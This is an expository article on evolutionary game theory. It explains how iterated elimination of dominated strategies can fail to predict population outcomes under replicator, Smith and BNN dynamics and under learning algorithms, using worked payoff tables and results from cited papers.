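# When Eliminating Dominated Strategies Fails to Predict an Evolving Population

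## Dominated strategies and evolving populations

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In its simplest form, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a numerical payoff for every combination of strategies. One of the oldest ways to predict play is to eliminate any strategy that earns less than another one against everything the opponents might do, since nobody has a reason to use it. Another strategy may then be just as bad in the smaller game that remains, so the process repeats until no more strategies can be eliminated.

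Evolutionary game theory uses the same payoff tables to study large populations in which everyone follows some strategy and successful strategies spread. They spread because their users have more offspring or attract imitators, or because people discover them by experimenting. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, trace much of economists' early interest to the hope that this process would justify the predictions of ordinary game theory by leading simple, short-sighted agents to behave as rational ones would. At a minimum, the agents would have to give up strategies that are always worse than another. But in many models part of the population keeps playing such strategies forever, and in some the whole population ends up playing them.

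### Dominance in one small table

Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. The table shows what a player earns by playing the row strategy against an opponent who plays the column strategy. The same payoffs apply to both players.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

B earns more than C in every column, so B strictly dominates C. This is the only such pair, because A earns more than both B and C against A and against B, but less than both against C. In general, a strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or some mixture of strategies, earns more than it does against everything opponents may do. It is weakly dominated if it never earns more than some other strategy and earns less in at least one situation. If C's payoff against itself were 6 instead of 2, B would dominate C only weakly, because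 the two would tie in the last column while B still earned more in the other two.

A mixture is a rule for choosing at random, such as tossing a coin to choose between A and B. The definition has to include mixtures because a mixture can dominate a strategy that no single strategy dominates. If the last entry is changed back to 2 and C's payoff against A is raised from 1 to 3, C does better than B against A and better than A against C, so neither A nor B dominates it. But the coin toss earns an average of 4, 3 and 3 in the three columns, where C earns 3, 1 and 2, so the coin toss strictly dominates C.

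If we delete C for both players in the original table, only A and B remain, and A earns 6 and 4 where B earns 2 and 2. B's only advantage was its payoff of 6 against C, which no longer matters once nobody plays C. A now strictly dominates B, so we delete B too. This process is called iterated elimination, and the game is dominance-solvable because it leaves each player with one strategy.

B's payoff exceeds C's by 1 against A, 1 against B and 4 against C. Against any mix of opponents, B's lead is a weighted average of these three numbers, so it is never less than 1. This minimum lead is the margin of dominance. In a finite game like this one, strict dominance always has a positive margin, but the weak dominance in the altered table has a margin of zero.

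### The case for elimination among rational players

Deleting C requires only that the player maximises expected payoff, since such a player will not choose C whatever they believe about the opponent. More generally, a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when no belief about the opponents makes it a best reply.

A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose A or C expects 3 from A and 4 from B, and is right to choose B. To rule B out, the player must also believe that the opponent is rational and will therefore avoid C. In a longer game, a third round of deletion would require the player to believe that the opponent believes the player is rational. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) build up the assumption this way in *Epistemic Game Theory*, adding one level of belief for each round. If all players are rational and believe in one another's rationality at every level, they choose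 only strategies that survive iterated elimination. Conversely, such players could choose any combination of surviving strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls this result the "fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory".

The theorem assumes that each player thinks the opponent's choice does not depend on his or her own. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who expects the other to mirror his or her choice can reasonably cooperate, even though cooperation is dominated. Nobody proposes the theorem as a description of how people behave. Dekel and Siniscalchi compare unlimited belief in rationality to perfect competition, a useful benchmark that no one takes literally.

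Another attraction is that the order of deletion doesn't matter for strict dominance in a finite game. A strictly dominated strategy stays dominated when the opponent has fewer options, and if the strategy that dominated it has already been deleted, some remaining strategy dominates both. Order can matter for weak dominance, because one strategy's advantage over another may depend on a single opposing strategy. If that opposing strategy is deleted first, the two tie and neither can eliminate the other. Pauly (2018), in *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination*, points out that different orders can then lead to different final games. Determining whether any order removes a particular strategy is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known, whereas for strict dominance one can simply keep deleting dominated strategies and see whether it is removed.

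### How often elimination settles a game

Eliminating dominated strategies leaves most games largely unchanged. In *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) studied two-player games where each player's actions are ranked at random against each of the opponent's actions. They counted a strategy as dominated only if a single other strategy dominates it. With two actions each, a game is dominance-solvable with probability 75 percent, because elimination fails only when neither player has a dominated action. A player has one if the same action ranks higher against both of the opponent's, which happens half of the time, so both players lack one a quarter of the time.

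If one player keeps two actions and the other has *n*, the exact probability is

$$\pi(2,n)=\frac{1\cdot 3\cdot 5\cdots(2n-1)}{2^{\,n-1}\,n!}$$

which comes to about 35 percent for ten actions and 11 percent for a hundred. When both players' lists grow, the fall is much steeper. In simulations of a million games for each size, the chance was under 5 percent once each player had seven or more actions. Partial answers are rare as well, since from about five actions each the average number of survivors is practically the full list. Elimination does better in lopsided games. A player with a hundred actions, facing an opponent with two, has only about five undominated ones on average.

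Games that people actually play are not random draws, so these figures might understate how often elimination solves them. Alon and colleagues therefore tested other kinds of games. Random symmetric games, the kind that a single population plays against itself, were solvable even less often, and so were 86 symmetric games with three actions each that other researchers had used in laboratory experiments. Games in which a higher choice by one player gives the other a reason to go higher too were solvable somewhat more often, but still less than 2 percent of the time with eight actions each. Allowing dominance by mixtures made little difference for the payoff distributions they simulated. So in most games of moderate size, elimination makes no sharp prediction that a population could contradict. The comparison between elimination and evolution concerns a special class of games, though one that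 theorists have studied a great deal.

Within that class, the argument from rationality is also weaker for human players. Solvable games with ten actions per player needed more than seven rounds of elimination on average. Alon and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment with 200 random three-by-three games and found that participants mostly made the equilibrium choice when it took one or two rounds to find, but did so much less often when it took three or more. Participants were also roughly twice as likely to play a dominated action if only a mixture dominated it. Evolution might be expected to help here, since selection can in principle work through many rounds without anyone thinking about them.

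### A population that does no reasoning

Members of an evolving population need not know the payoff table. Hofbauer and Sandholm grant that an agent who notices that a strategy is strictly dominated should avoid it, but they doubt that agents in large, complicated games can be relied on to notice. To do so, an agent must know what every strategy would earn in every situation and compare the results. The agents in their model follow rules of thumb that respond to current payoffs, and an animal with an inherited habit does not respond even to those.

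What the theory tracks instead is the population state, the list of shares of the population using each strategy. Say that half the population plays A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, and that everyone meets opponents at random. A then earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.2 on average. The best-known rule for how the shares move is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

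$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\bigl[F_i(x)-\bar F(x)\bigr]$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of strategy *i*, the dot marks its rate of change, *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the strategy's payoff in the population state *x*, and *F̄*(*x*) is the population's average payoff. Each share's per-capita growth rate equals its strategy's payoff minus the average. In the example the average is 3.18, and a short time step of 0.1 gives the following.

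| Strategy | Share | Payoff | Payoff minus average | Share after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 4.2 | +1.02 | 0.551 |
| B | 0.300 | 2.8 | −0.38 | 0.289 |
| C | 0.200 | 1.2 | −1.98 | 0.160 |

C shrinks fastest here, but it need not shrink at every moment. If the population instead starts with 15 percent A, 1 percent B and 84 percent C, the payoffs are 0.94, 5.36 and 1.84, and the average is 1.74. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the average, and A's low payoff pulls the average below C's. The share of C therefore rises for a while, even though B strictly dominates it. Under this equation, however, C's share cannot grow relative to B's.

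The replicator equation describes more than one process. In the biological reading, payoff is the rate of reproduction, and subtracting the average keeps the shares adding up to one. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, list three kinds of imitation that also produce the equation. In each, an agent meets another at random and may copy that agent's strategy. In the first, the chance of copying rises with the other's payoff; in the second, it falls with the agent's own; in the third, it is proportional to the other's payoff advantage, and zero if there is none. Users of B and C meet at a rate proportional to the product of their shares, so under the third rule the net flow from C to B is that product times B's payoff advantage. Adding up the flows between all pairs of strategies gives the replicator equation.

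In search, an agent picks a strategy from all those possible and adopts it if it has a higher payoff, so the agent can introduce a strategy that nobody was using. Dynamics with this property are called innovative. Pure imitation and reproduction without mutation can only change the shares of strategies already present. Under the replicator equation, for example, a population made up entirely of C players would stay that way forever, and the dominated strategy would survive trivially. To avoid such cases, researchers usually start from a state in which every strategy is present.

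With that proviso, a strategy that iterated elimination deletes also disappears from the population under the replicator equation, but that equation is only one of many rules for how a population evolves. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, counts a strategy as eliminated if its share of the population tends to zero over time, and as surviving otherwise. A strategy whose share keeps swinging between almost nothing and a third of the population therefore survives.

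There is reason to expect trouble with other rules, because elimination by single strategies uses only the order of the payoffs. If C's row in the original table changes from 1, 1, 2 to 1.99, 1.99, 2, every column keeps its ranking, so the same strategies are eliminated in the same rounds and A still remains. The margin, however, drops from 1 to 0.01. Under the replicator equation, B's per-head growth exceeds C's by exactly the payoff gap, so where C is rare, B gains on it at about a hundredth of the old speed. An outside influence worth 0.05 per head in C's favour, such as one from copying habits, would hardly slow B's gains on C in the first table, but in the second it would make B lose ground to C for as long as C stayed rare.

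Dominance by mixtures does depend on the sizes of payoffs, and it can be just as delicate. In the version where C earns 3 against A, lowering A's payoff against itself from 6 to 3.2 leaves the ranking in that column as A, C, B. But a mixture of A and B must now put more than five sixths of its weight on A to do better than C against A, and less than two thirds on A to do better than C against C. No mixture can do both, so C is no longer dominated.

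## A game solved in two rounds under the replicator equation

If every strategy is present at the start, elimination predicts correctly in the limit under the replicator equation, however small the margin of dominance. But the margin affects how long the dominated strategies take to die out, and even in a game with only two rounds of elimination, the delay can be long enough to change the outcome.

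### Why a dominated strategy disappears

Suppose strategy *i* strictly dominates strategy *j*. The population average in the replicator equation is the same for both, so it drops out when we subtract one per-head growth rate from the other:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j}=F_i(x)-F_j(x)$$

The logarithm of the ratio therefore changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap, and other strategies matter only through their effect on that gap. If the margin of dominance is ε, the gap is always at least ε, and adding it up over time gives

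$$\frac{x_j(t)}{x_i(t)}\le\frac{x_j(0)}{x_i(0)}\,\exp(-\varepsilon t)$$

Since *i*'s share cannot exceed 1, *j*'s share must tend to zero. In one unit of time, a constant payoff lead of 1 multiplies the ratio of the leading strategy's share to the other's by about 2.72. The ratio of *j* to *i* therefore falls by a factor of a thousand within 6.9/ε units, which is about 7 units for a margin of 1 and 690 for a margin of 0.01.

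Akin proved this for the replicator equation in 1980. Viossat's version of the proof also covers dominance by a mixture. A mixture has no share of its own, so Viossat takes the average of ln *x* over the strategies in it, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. The difference between this average and ln *x*ⱼ grows at a rate of at least ε. Since the average is never above zero, ln *x*ⱼ must fall without limit.

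The proof requires every strategy to be present at the start, since an absent strategy cannot eliminate another. It also works with separate generations if a single strategy *i* dominates *j*, because each generation multiplies the ratio of *i* to *j* by the ratio of their fitnesses, which is always above 1.

### Monotone dynamics and later rounds

Nachbar showed in 1990 that this argument also works for all monotone dynamics, the rules under which a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher per-head growth rate. If *i* earns more than *j* in every population state, it also grows faster in every state. Growth rates vary continuously with the state, so the gap between the two rates has a minimum above zero, and *j* again shrinks exponentially relative to *i*.

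Viossat considers payoffs in food, territory or money, which an increasing function converts into fitness. The speed of elimination then depends on the difference in growth rates instead of the difference in payoffs. If fitness is the square root of food, for example, an animal that finds 101 units where another finds 100 has a payoff 1 higher but a growth rate only about 0.05 higher. Elimination therefore takes about twenty times as long as under the replicator equation.

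In 1992, Samuelson and Zhang extended the result to strategies dominated by a mixture, for rules under which mixtures with higher payoffs also have higher growth rates. Under other monotone rules, a strategy dominated only by a mixture may survive.

Some rules eliminate dominated strategies without being monotone. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, studied agents who each look at one other agent and copy that agent's strategy if it has just earned more than their own, however small the difference. Suppose a risky strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 against a safe one, which always earns 3. When 40 percent of the population use the risky strategy, it earns 4 on average, more than the safe one, but it still declines because most of its users have just earned 0. Yet Loginov proved that if iterated elimination removes only strategies dominated by a single other strategy, the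 strategies it removes still die out under this rule.

The same argument covers later rounds of elimination. Suppose *i* dominates *j* only after *k* is deleted. Once *k*'s share is small enough, its effect on payoffs cannot cancel *i*'s advantage, and the ratio of *i* to *j* grows exponentially. The ratio may fall before then, but only for a finite time and so by a finite factor, which the later growth makes up. A finite game has finitely many rounds, so every strategy that elimination deletes eventually disappears. But the proof does not limit how far the ratio can fall first.

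### How far the winner falls first

The following game has two rounds of elimination, and ε can be any positive number.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **C** | 0.9 − ε | 0.9 − ε | 2 − ε |

B earns ε more than C in every column, so we delete C. A then earns 1 where B earns 0.9, so we delete B. Elimination therefore predicts that everyone plays A.

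In a population where C has share *c*, A earns 1 − *c* and B earns 0.9 + 1.1*c*. A's payoff exceeds B's by 0.1 − 2.1*c*, which is positive only if *c* is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. Above that level, A's share falls relative to B's, because B earns 2 against C and A earns 0.

Start with 1 percent A and 49.5 percent each of B and C. The ratio of C to B is exp(−ε*t*), since the gap between them is always ε. While A is rare, C's share is thus close to 1/(1 + exp(ε*t*)), and it takes until *t* = (ln 20)/ε, or about 3/ε, to reach 1/21. The logarithm of A's ratio to B falls over that time by

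$$\int_0^{(\ln 20)/\varepsilon}\left(\frac{2.1}{1+\exp(\varepsilon t)}-0.1\right)dt=\frac{2.1\ln(40/21)-0.1\ln 20}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{1.05}{\varepsilon}$$

The ratio falls by a factor of about exp(1.05/ε), which is roughly 3 for ε = 1 and 38,000 for ε = 0.1 (calculated with the unrounded exponent). This approximation ignores A's own share. Including it lowers the factors to 2.8 and 37,000, as in the table below.

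| ε | Factor by which A's ratio to B falls | A begins to gain on B at time | Lowest number of A players per 10,000 | A overtakes B at time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3 | 66 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 6 | 23 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 190 | 15 | 1 | 112 |
| 0.1 | 37,000 | 30 | 0.005 | 184 |

A wins in every row, as the theorem implies. But for ε = 0.1, B makes up more than 90 percent of the population from about time 22 to time 162. During that period, B would look firmly established to an observer, even though elimination rules it out.

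If ε were zero, B and C would earn the same, C would keep half of the population, and A would die out. Elimination would then delete nothing, since A does worse than both B and C against C. An arbitrarily small ε is enough for elimination to leave only A, but for a long time it hardly changes what the population does.

The starting shares matter as much as the margin. With 10 percent C and 89 percent B at the start, and ε still at 0.1, A's ratio to B falls by a factor of only about 1.5. Leaving out B reverses the result. C then outperforms A whenever C's share is above about 9.5 percent, so a population that starts with 1 percent A and 99 percent C ends up playing only C. C survives here, although elimination deletes it first, because B, the strategy that dominates it, is absent from the population.

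### When A drops below one individual

The replicator equation treats shares as infinitely divisible. In a population of 10,000, the starting share of 1 percent is 100 individuals, and for ε = 0.1 the equation reduces A to 0.005 of an individual. Births, deaths and imitation are partly random, but while A is rare, its expected number stays close to the equation's value. The probability that anyone still plays A cannot exceed the expected number of A players, so at the lowest point it is at most about 1 in 200. A is almost certainly gone by then. Once it is gone, C dies out too, and everyone plays B.

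For ε = 1, A falls to a low of 66 individuals and would probably recover. The same two-round elimination argument therefore predicts correctly in one case and probably fails in the other.

Mutation or experimentation could later bring A back. Once C is gone, a new A player among B players earns 1 while the B players earn 0.9, so selection favours A, although several newcomers might be lost by chance before one spreads. New C players will also appear from time to time, but selection still favours A as long as they stay below 1/21 of the population. *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2015) cites a more general proof by Cabrales for a version of the replicator equation with random shocks and mutation. The proof shows that if the mutation rates are small and of similar size, strategies that iterated elimination deletes are very likely to be negligible after a long time.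 Elimination may therefore predict the distant future of a population correctly but be wrong for a very long time before then.

### The same delay in learning

Individual players who learn from experience can get stuck in the same way. In a standard algorithm called multiplicative weights, a player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and chooses each action with a probability proportional to an exponential of its total. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, note that the replicator equation is the continuous-time limit of this algorithm. The log ratio of two actions' probabilities depends on the gap between their totals, so an action that did badly early on stays unlikely to be chosen until its later payoffs make up the difference.

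Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013) give a very simple example in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past record, which amounts to picking the action with the highest running total of payoffs. Their game has three actions, X, Y and Z. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

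| | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | −1 | −ε |
| **Y** | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| **Z** | ε | ε | 0 |

Z dominates X, and once X is eliminated, Z also dominates Y. Suppose both players begin with X. Y would have earned 1 in that round, so both switch to Y. Each further round adds nothing to Y's total and only ε to Z's, so Z needs about 1/ε rounds to catch up. If ε is 0.001, a single bad opening round keeps both players away from the solution for about a thousand rounds. The delay is inversely proportional to ε, but Brandt and colleagues describe it as exponential because a payoff of 2⁻ᵏ takes only about *k* binary digits to write down.

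With more rounds of elimination, the delays compound. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) shows this with a two-player game called Diamond in the Rough, in which each player has *K* actions. In the three-action version below, the row player's payoff comes first, and *c* is a large penalty.

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −*c* | 1, −*c* |
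| **row 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −*c* |
| **row 3** | −*c*, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Higher-numbered actions earn more, but a player who moves too far ahead of the other incurs a penalty. Row 2 dominates row 1. Once row 1 is eliminated, column 2 dominates column 1. Eliminating column 1 removes the risk of a penalty for row 3, so row 3 dominates row 2, and column 3 then dominates column 2. The full game takes 2*K* − 2 rounds of elimination and leaves both players on action *K*, where each earns the highest payoff in the game.

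Wu and colleagues analysed dual averaging, a large family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and fictitious play. They assumed that the weight given to new payoffs never increases and that *c* is at least 3*K*². They proved there is at least a one-in-four chance that one of the players puts no probability on the final action in any round up to 3ᴷ⁻². This holds even if both players learn after every round what each of their actions would have earned on average.

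The delay grows so quickly because every action looks good until the opponent switches to another action. By then the action has built up a large total payoff, and the number of further rounds needed to offset it is proportional to the time already elapsed. Each stage therefore multiplies the elapsed time. The proof rescales payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, so the margin at each stage is 1/*c*. With *c* = 3*K*², going from 10 to 20 actions makes the margin four times smaller but raises the guaranteed delay from 6,561 rounds to about 387 million, an increase too large for small margins alone to explain.

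This is consistent with the theorem for the replicator equation, since the dominated actions do eventually disappear. Other researchers had already shown that multiplicative weights quickly removes an action that is dominated from the start. Wu and colleagues also warn against comparing the number of learning rounds with speeds in a continuous-time model, where the unit of time is arbitrary. The warning applies to the times in the table for A, B and C, but not to the depth of A's fall, which is the same however fast the population moves along its path.

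Long chains of elimination also occur in familiar economic models. Wu and colleagues use Akerlof's market for used cars, in which only the sellers know the quality of each car. Suppose good, medium and bad cars are equally common and worth $1,000, $500 and nothing to buyers. Buyers will then pay at most $500, the average value, but the owners of good cars want at least $800, so they leave. The average value falls to $250. The owners of medium cars want $400, so they leave too, and only worthless cars remain. The chain grows longer with more grades of quality, and in simulations with 50 and 200 sellers, standard learning algorithms were slow to reach the collapse that elimination predicts.

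### Why low regret is not enough

These algorithms are designed to have no regret, which means that in the long run a player earns on average at least as much as any single fixed action would have earned. A player with no regret can still use dominated actions. Suppose two players choose between two actions that pay each of them 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not, and each action has an improved copy that always pays 1 more than the original. If the players alternate in step between the two original actions, they earn 10 every round. Sticking to one improved copy would have earned 11 half the time and 1 the other half, or 6 on average, so neither player has any regret, even though both use a strictly dominated action in every round. Piliouras and colleagues constructed no-regret algorithms that settle into patterns like this, with play entirely on dominated outcomes.

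A stricter standard measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it came up. This standard would detect the mistake in this example, but it does little against long chains. For Diamond in the Rough with ten actions and a penalty of 10, Wu and colleagues considered one of the best algorithms designed to meet it. After 10 trillion rounds, the algorithm's guarantee limits the gain from such replacements to about one billionth per round. The algorithm could still meet that guarantee without ever playing the solution, while earning at most half the solution's payoff.

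### Forgetting the past

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose giving old payoffs less and less weight. Their algorithm, Exp3-DH, multiplies all running totals by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new payoff. At round *t*, a payoff from round *s* has weight (*s*/*t*)^β, where β controls how fast the player forgets. For a game with 20 actions, they set β to 40, so a payoff from nine tenths of the way through the history counts only about 1.5 percent as much as the newest one.

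Each stage still takes extra time, but it now multiplies the elapsed time by a factor close to 1. If β is about as large as the number of elimination rounds, the whole chain multiplies the time by at most about 8 divided by the margin. Wu and colleagues proved that, for players who see only a noisy payoff for the action they took, the number of rounds of play needed is polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions and the inverse of the margin. In their simulations of the 20-action game, five other algorithms completed only 5 or 6 of the 38 elimination rounds in 100 million rounds of play, while Exp3-DH got much further.

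*Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gives a faster method that does not use the history of play. The players start from any actions. One at a time, each tries every action while the others hold theirs fixed, and picks the best. Once everyone has picked, they all switch together and repeat the process. A best reply to actions that survive a given number of rounds of elimination survives at least one more. After as many repetitions as there are rounds, the players' actions therefore survive all of them. The number of trials is roughly the number of rounds times the number of players times the number of actions, divided by the square of the margin. In the game with A, B and C, two players who start at C would move to B and then to A.

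This procedure relies on the players taking turns, which a large population would not do. But a population can disregard the past in a similar way if its members occasionally reconsider and switch to the current best reply. Viossat notes that this rule also eliminates strategies over successive rounds. Suppose people reconsider once per unit of time on average, starting again from 1 percent A and equal shares of B and C. At first, everyone who reconsiders picks B. C's share falls below 1/21 after about 2.3 units, and from then on they pick A, which has a majority by about time 3. A's share never drops below about 0.1 percent, or 10 individuals in 10,000, and even if A vanished, people could take it up again. These figures are the same for every positive ε, because people choose B over C however small its lead. The rule requires them to recognise the best reply even when its lead is tiny.

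## Rock-paper-scissors with an inferior copy of one strategy

If people always switch to the current best reply, they abandon a dominated strategy, however small the margin by which it is dominated. But people who switch to any strategy that does better than their present one may adopt a dominated strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm constructed a game in which this keeps happening, so the dominated strategy never dies out, even though elimination deletes it in the first round.

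### The game

In this version of rock-paper-scissors, a loss subtracts more than a win adds. A draw scores 0, a win 1 and a loss −2. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a fourth strategy, a copy of Scissors that scores *d* less against every opponent.

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | against the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
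| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Copy** | −2 − *d* | 1 − *d* | −*d* | −*d* |

Scissors dominates the copy by a margin of exactly *d*. Once we delete the copy, none of the other three strategies is dominated, so elimination stops. It predicts only that nobody plays the copy. The game has one Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could earn more by switching. In that equilibrium, a third of the population plays each of Rock, Paper and Scissors.

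### Two rules for people who search

Under the replicator equation the copy would die out, as the previous section showed. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider people who search among all the strategies instead of imitating. Under the Smith rule, from 1984, a person who reconsiders switches to another strategy with a probability proportional to how much more it earns than the person's present one. Writing [*u*]₊ for *u* when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the shares change according to

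$$\dot x_i=\sum_j x_j\,[F_i(x)-F_j(x)]_+-x_i\sum_j[F_j(x)-F_i(x)]_+$$

The first sum counts people arriving at strategy *i* and the second counts people leaving it. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, or BNN, people compare the new strategy with the population average instead of with their own payoff:

$$\dot x_i=[F_i(x)-\bar F(x)]_+-x_i\sum_j[F_j(x)-\bar F(x)]_+$$

Brown and von Neumann introduced this equation in 1950 to compute optimal strategies, and Nash used a closely related map to prove that equilibria exist. Berger and Hofbauer (2004), in *Irrational Behavior in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash Dynamics*, suggest thinking of it as describing a population with constant turnover. Randomly chosen players leave, and their replacements adopt only strategies that earn more than the average, favouring those that exceed the average by the most.

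Both rules are innovative and help rare strategies. Suppose *d* is 0.1 and the population is 10 percent Rock, 60 percent Paper, 29 percent Scissors and 1 percent copy. The table shows each strategy's payoff and per-head growth rate under the three rules.

| Strategy | Share | Payoff | Replicator | Smith | BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.10 | −0.9 | −0.63 | −2.9 | −1.2 |
| Paper | 0.60 | −0.5 | −0.23 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
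| Scissors | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Copy | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 59.9 | 55.9 |

Under the replicator equation, the per-head growth rate of Scissors exceeds that of the copy by exactly *d*. Under the Smith rule, the copy grows about 26 times as fast per head as Scissors. Paper players would gain 0.8 by switching to the copy and 0.9 by switching to Scissors, so nearly as many switch to the copy. Because the copy has far fewer users, these arrivals increase its share by a much larger proportion. Mertikopoulos and Viossat describe such rules as a two-step process in which people first pick a candidate strategy and then decide whether to adopt it. If they pick from a list of all strategies, they are as likely to consider a rare strategy as a common one. Some imitation rules also favour rare strategies.

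This advantage disappears as the copy becomes common, and it depends on people leaving Rock and Paper. The copy can therefore last only if the population's mix of strategies keeps changing.

### Why play keeps cycling

Without the copy, everyone earns −1/3 at the equilibrium. If 10 percent of the population then switches from Rock to Paper, Rock's payoff falls by 0.2 and Paper's by 0.1, while that of Scissors rises by 0.3. Paper now earns more than Rock, which makes further switches from Rock to Paper attractive. Scissors earns even more, so the population turns towards Scissors, and later towards Rock.

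If a win paid 2 and a loss −1, the same switch would leave Paper earning 0.1 less than Rock, and people would have a reason to go back. In general, let a win pay *a* and a loss −*b*, let *z*ᵢ be the change in strategy *i*'s share, and let Δ*F*ᵢ be the resulting change in its payoff. Then

$$\sum_i z_i\,\Delta F_i=\frac{b-a}{2}\sum_i z_i^2$$

When *b* is larger than *a*, the right-hand side is positive. Strategies that gain users then tend to gain payoff relative to those that lose users, which pushes the population away from equilibrium. Berger and Hofbauer used this to prove that paths starting near the equilibrium spiral outwards under BNN. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved the same for the Smith rule and many similar rules.

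The spiral cannot reach the edge, where some strategy would have no users. If nearly everyone plays Rock, for example, people who search discover Paper and the population moves back inwards. Since the population spirals outwards near the equilibrium and inwards near the edge, there must be a closed loop in between that it can follow forever.

### Why the copy keeps up with the original

Now add the copy, at first with *d* = 0, so that it earns exactly as much as Scissors. People who reconsider are equally likely to choose either one, and users of either one are equally likely to leave. If *r* is the rate at which each user leaves for other strategies, the difference between the two shares follows

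$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_S-x_C)=-r\,(x_S-x_C)$$

Both strategies gain the same number of people, but the more common one loses more, so the difference between them shrinks as long as people keep leaving. Berger and Hofbauer compare this to the "principle of insufficient reason", by which someone with no reason to prefer either of two options gives them equal probability. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the ratio of the two shares never changes.

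On the cycle, Scissors and the copy end up with equal shares. The cycle goes around the states in which the two together have a third of the population, so at times they have more than a third, and the copy alone then has more than a sixth.

If *d* is slightly above zero, Scissors gains only slightly more people than the copy does. Under BNN, this advantage can widen the difference between their shares at a rate of at most *d*, while turnover shrinks the difference at a rate of *r* times its size. If *r* never falls below 0.5, for example, the difference eventually cannot exceed 2*d*. With *d* = 0.01, Scissors would then lead by at most two percentage points. The effect of the margin of dominance therefore depends on its size relative to the speed at which people change strategies.

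The cycle also persists when *d* is small. When *d* is zero, the population returns to the cycle after a small disturbance, so the cycle lies inside a region whose boundary the population crosses only inwards. Lowering one payoff by a tiny amount changes the directions of movement too little to let the population out. Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that for small enough *d*, from most starting points, the copy's share stays above some positive level forever and repeatedly exceeds one sixth. They could raise the one sixth to any number below one half by making the three original strategies unequal.

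Berger and Hofbauer had already made this argument for BNN, using a payoff of −3 for losing and an inferior copy of Paper. In earlier examples by other researchers, only a mixture of strategies dominated the one that survived. Berger and Hofbauer showed that a strategy can survive even when a single other strategy dominates it. In their simulations, the cycle kept the copy in the population until its payoff was about 0.47 below Paper's.

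### What happens when play settles

The copy can survive only if the population keeps changing. Under the Smith rule and BNN, the population stops changing only at a Nash equilibrium, where everyone uses a best reply, and the copy is never a best reply. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that even simple rules lead people to the best strategies once payoffs stop changing. While payoffs keep changing, a strategy that is never the best can still be better than what many people are using.

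BNN allows an unusually direct comparison, since the copy can die out or survive in the same game and with the same *d*. Suppose that exactly a third of the population plays Rock, a third plays Paper, and the rest are divided equally between Scissors and the copy. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all earn the same, and the shares of Rock and Paper stay at exactly a third. The copy only loses users, and its share follows

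$$\dot x_C=-3d\,x_C^2$$

With *d* = 0.1, the copy falls from a sixth of the population to 1 percent in about 313 units of time and keeps falling. But if *d* is small, most populations that start elsewhere end up cycling, and the copy survives in them.

Elimination would also succeed if a win gained more than a loss took away. The population would then spiral in to the equilibrium, and the copy would vanish. In a game with only two strategies, a dominated strategy cannot survive under the Smith rule, because nobody using the better strategy would switch to the worse one. To survive, it needs at least two other strategies that keep supplying people for whom switching to it is an improvement.

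Such cycles are hard to rule out in general. Hofbauer and Sandholm cite earlier proofs that no reasonable evolutionary rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. They suggest that in any game where a rule of the kind they study fails to settle, one could add a dominated strategy that survives, but they have not proved this for every such game.

### How inferior the copy can be

The proof works for a small enough *d* but does not establish how small. To find out, Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated the game with payoffs of 0, −2 and 1. The table shows the largest *d* for which the copy's share keeps returning to at least a given level.

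| Share that the copy keeps reaching | Largest *d* under BNN | Largest *d* under Smith |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 5 percent | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1 percent | 0.22 | 0.66 |

A margin of 0.66 is about two thirds of the difference between a win and a draw, so the copy can survive even when its disadvantage is large enough to matter. At that margin, however, its share of the population peaks at only about 1 percent. For the copy to keep a tenth of the population, *d* must be less than half as large.

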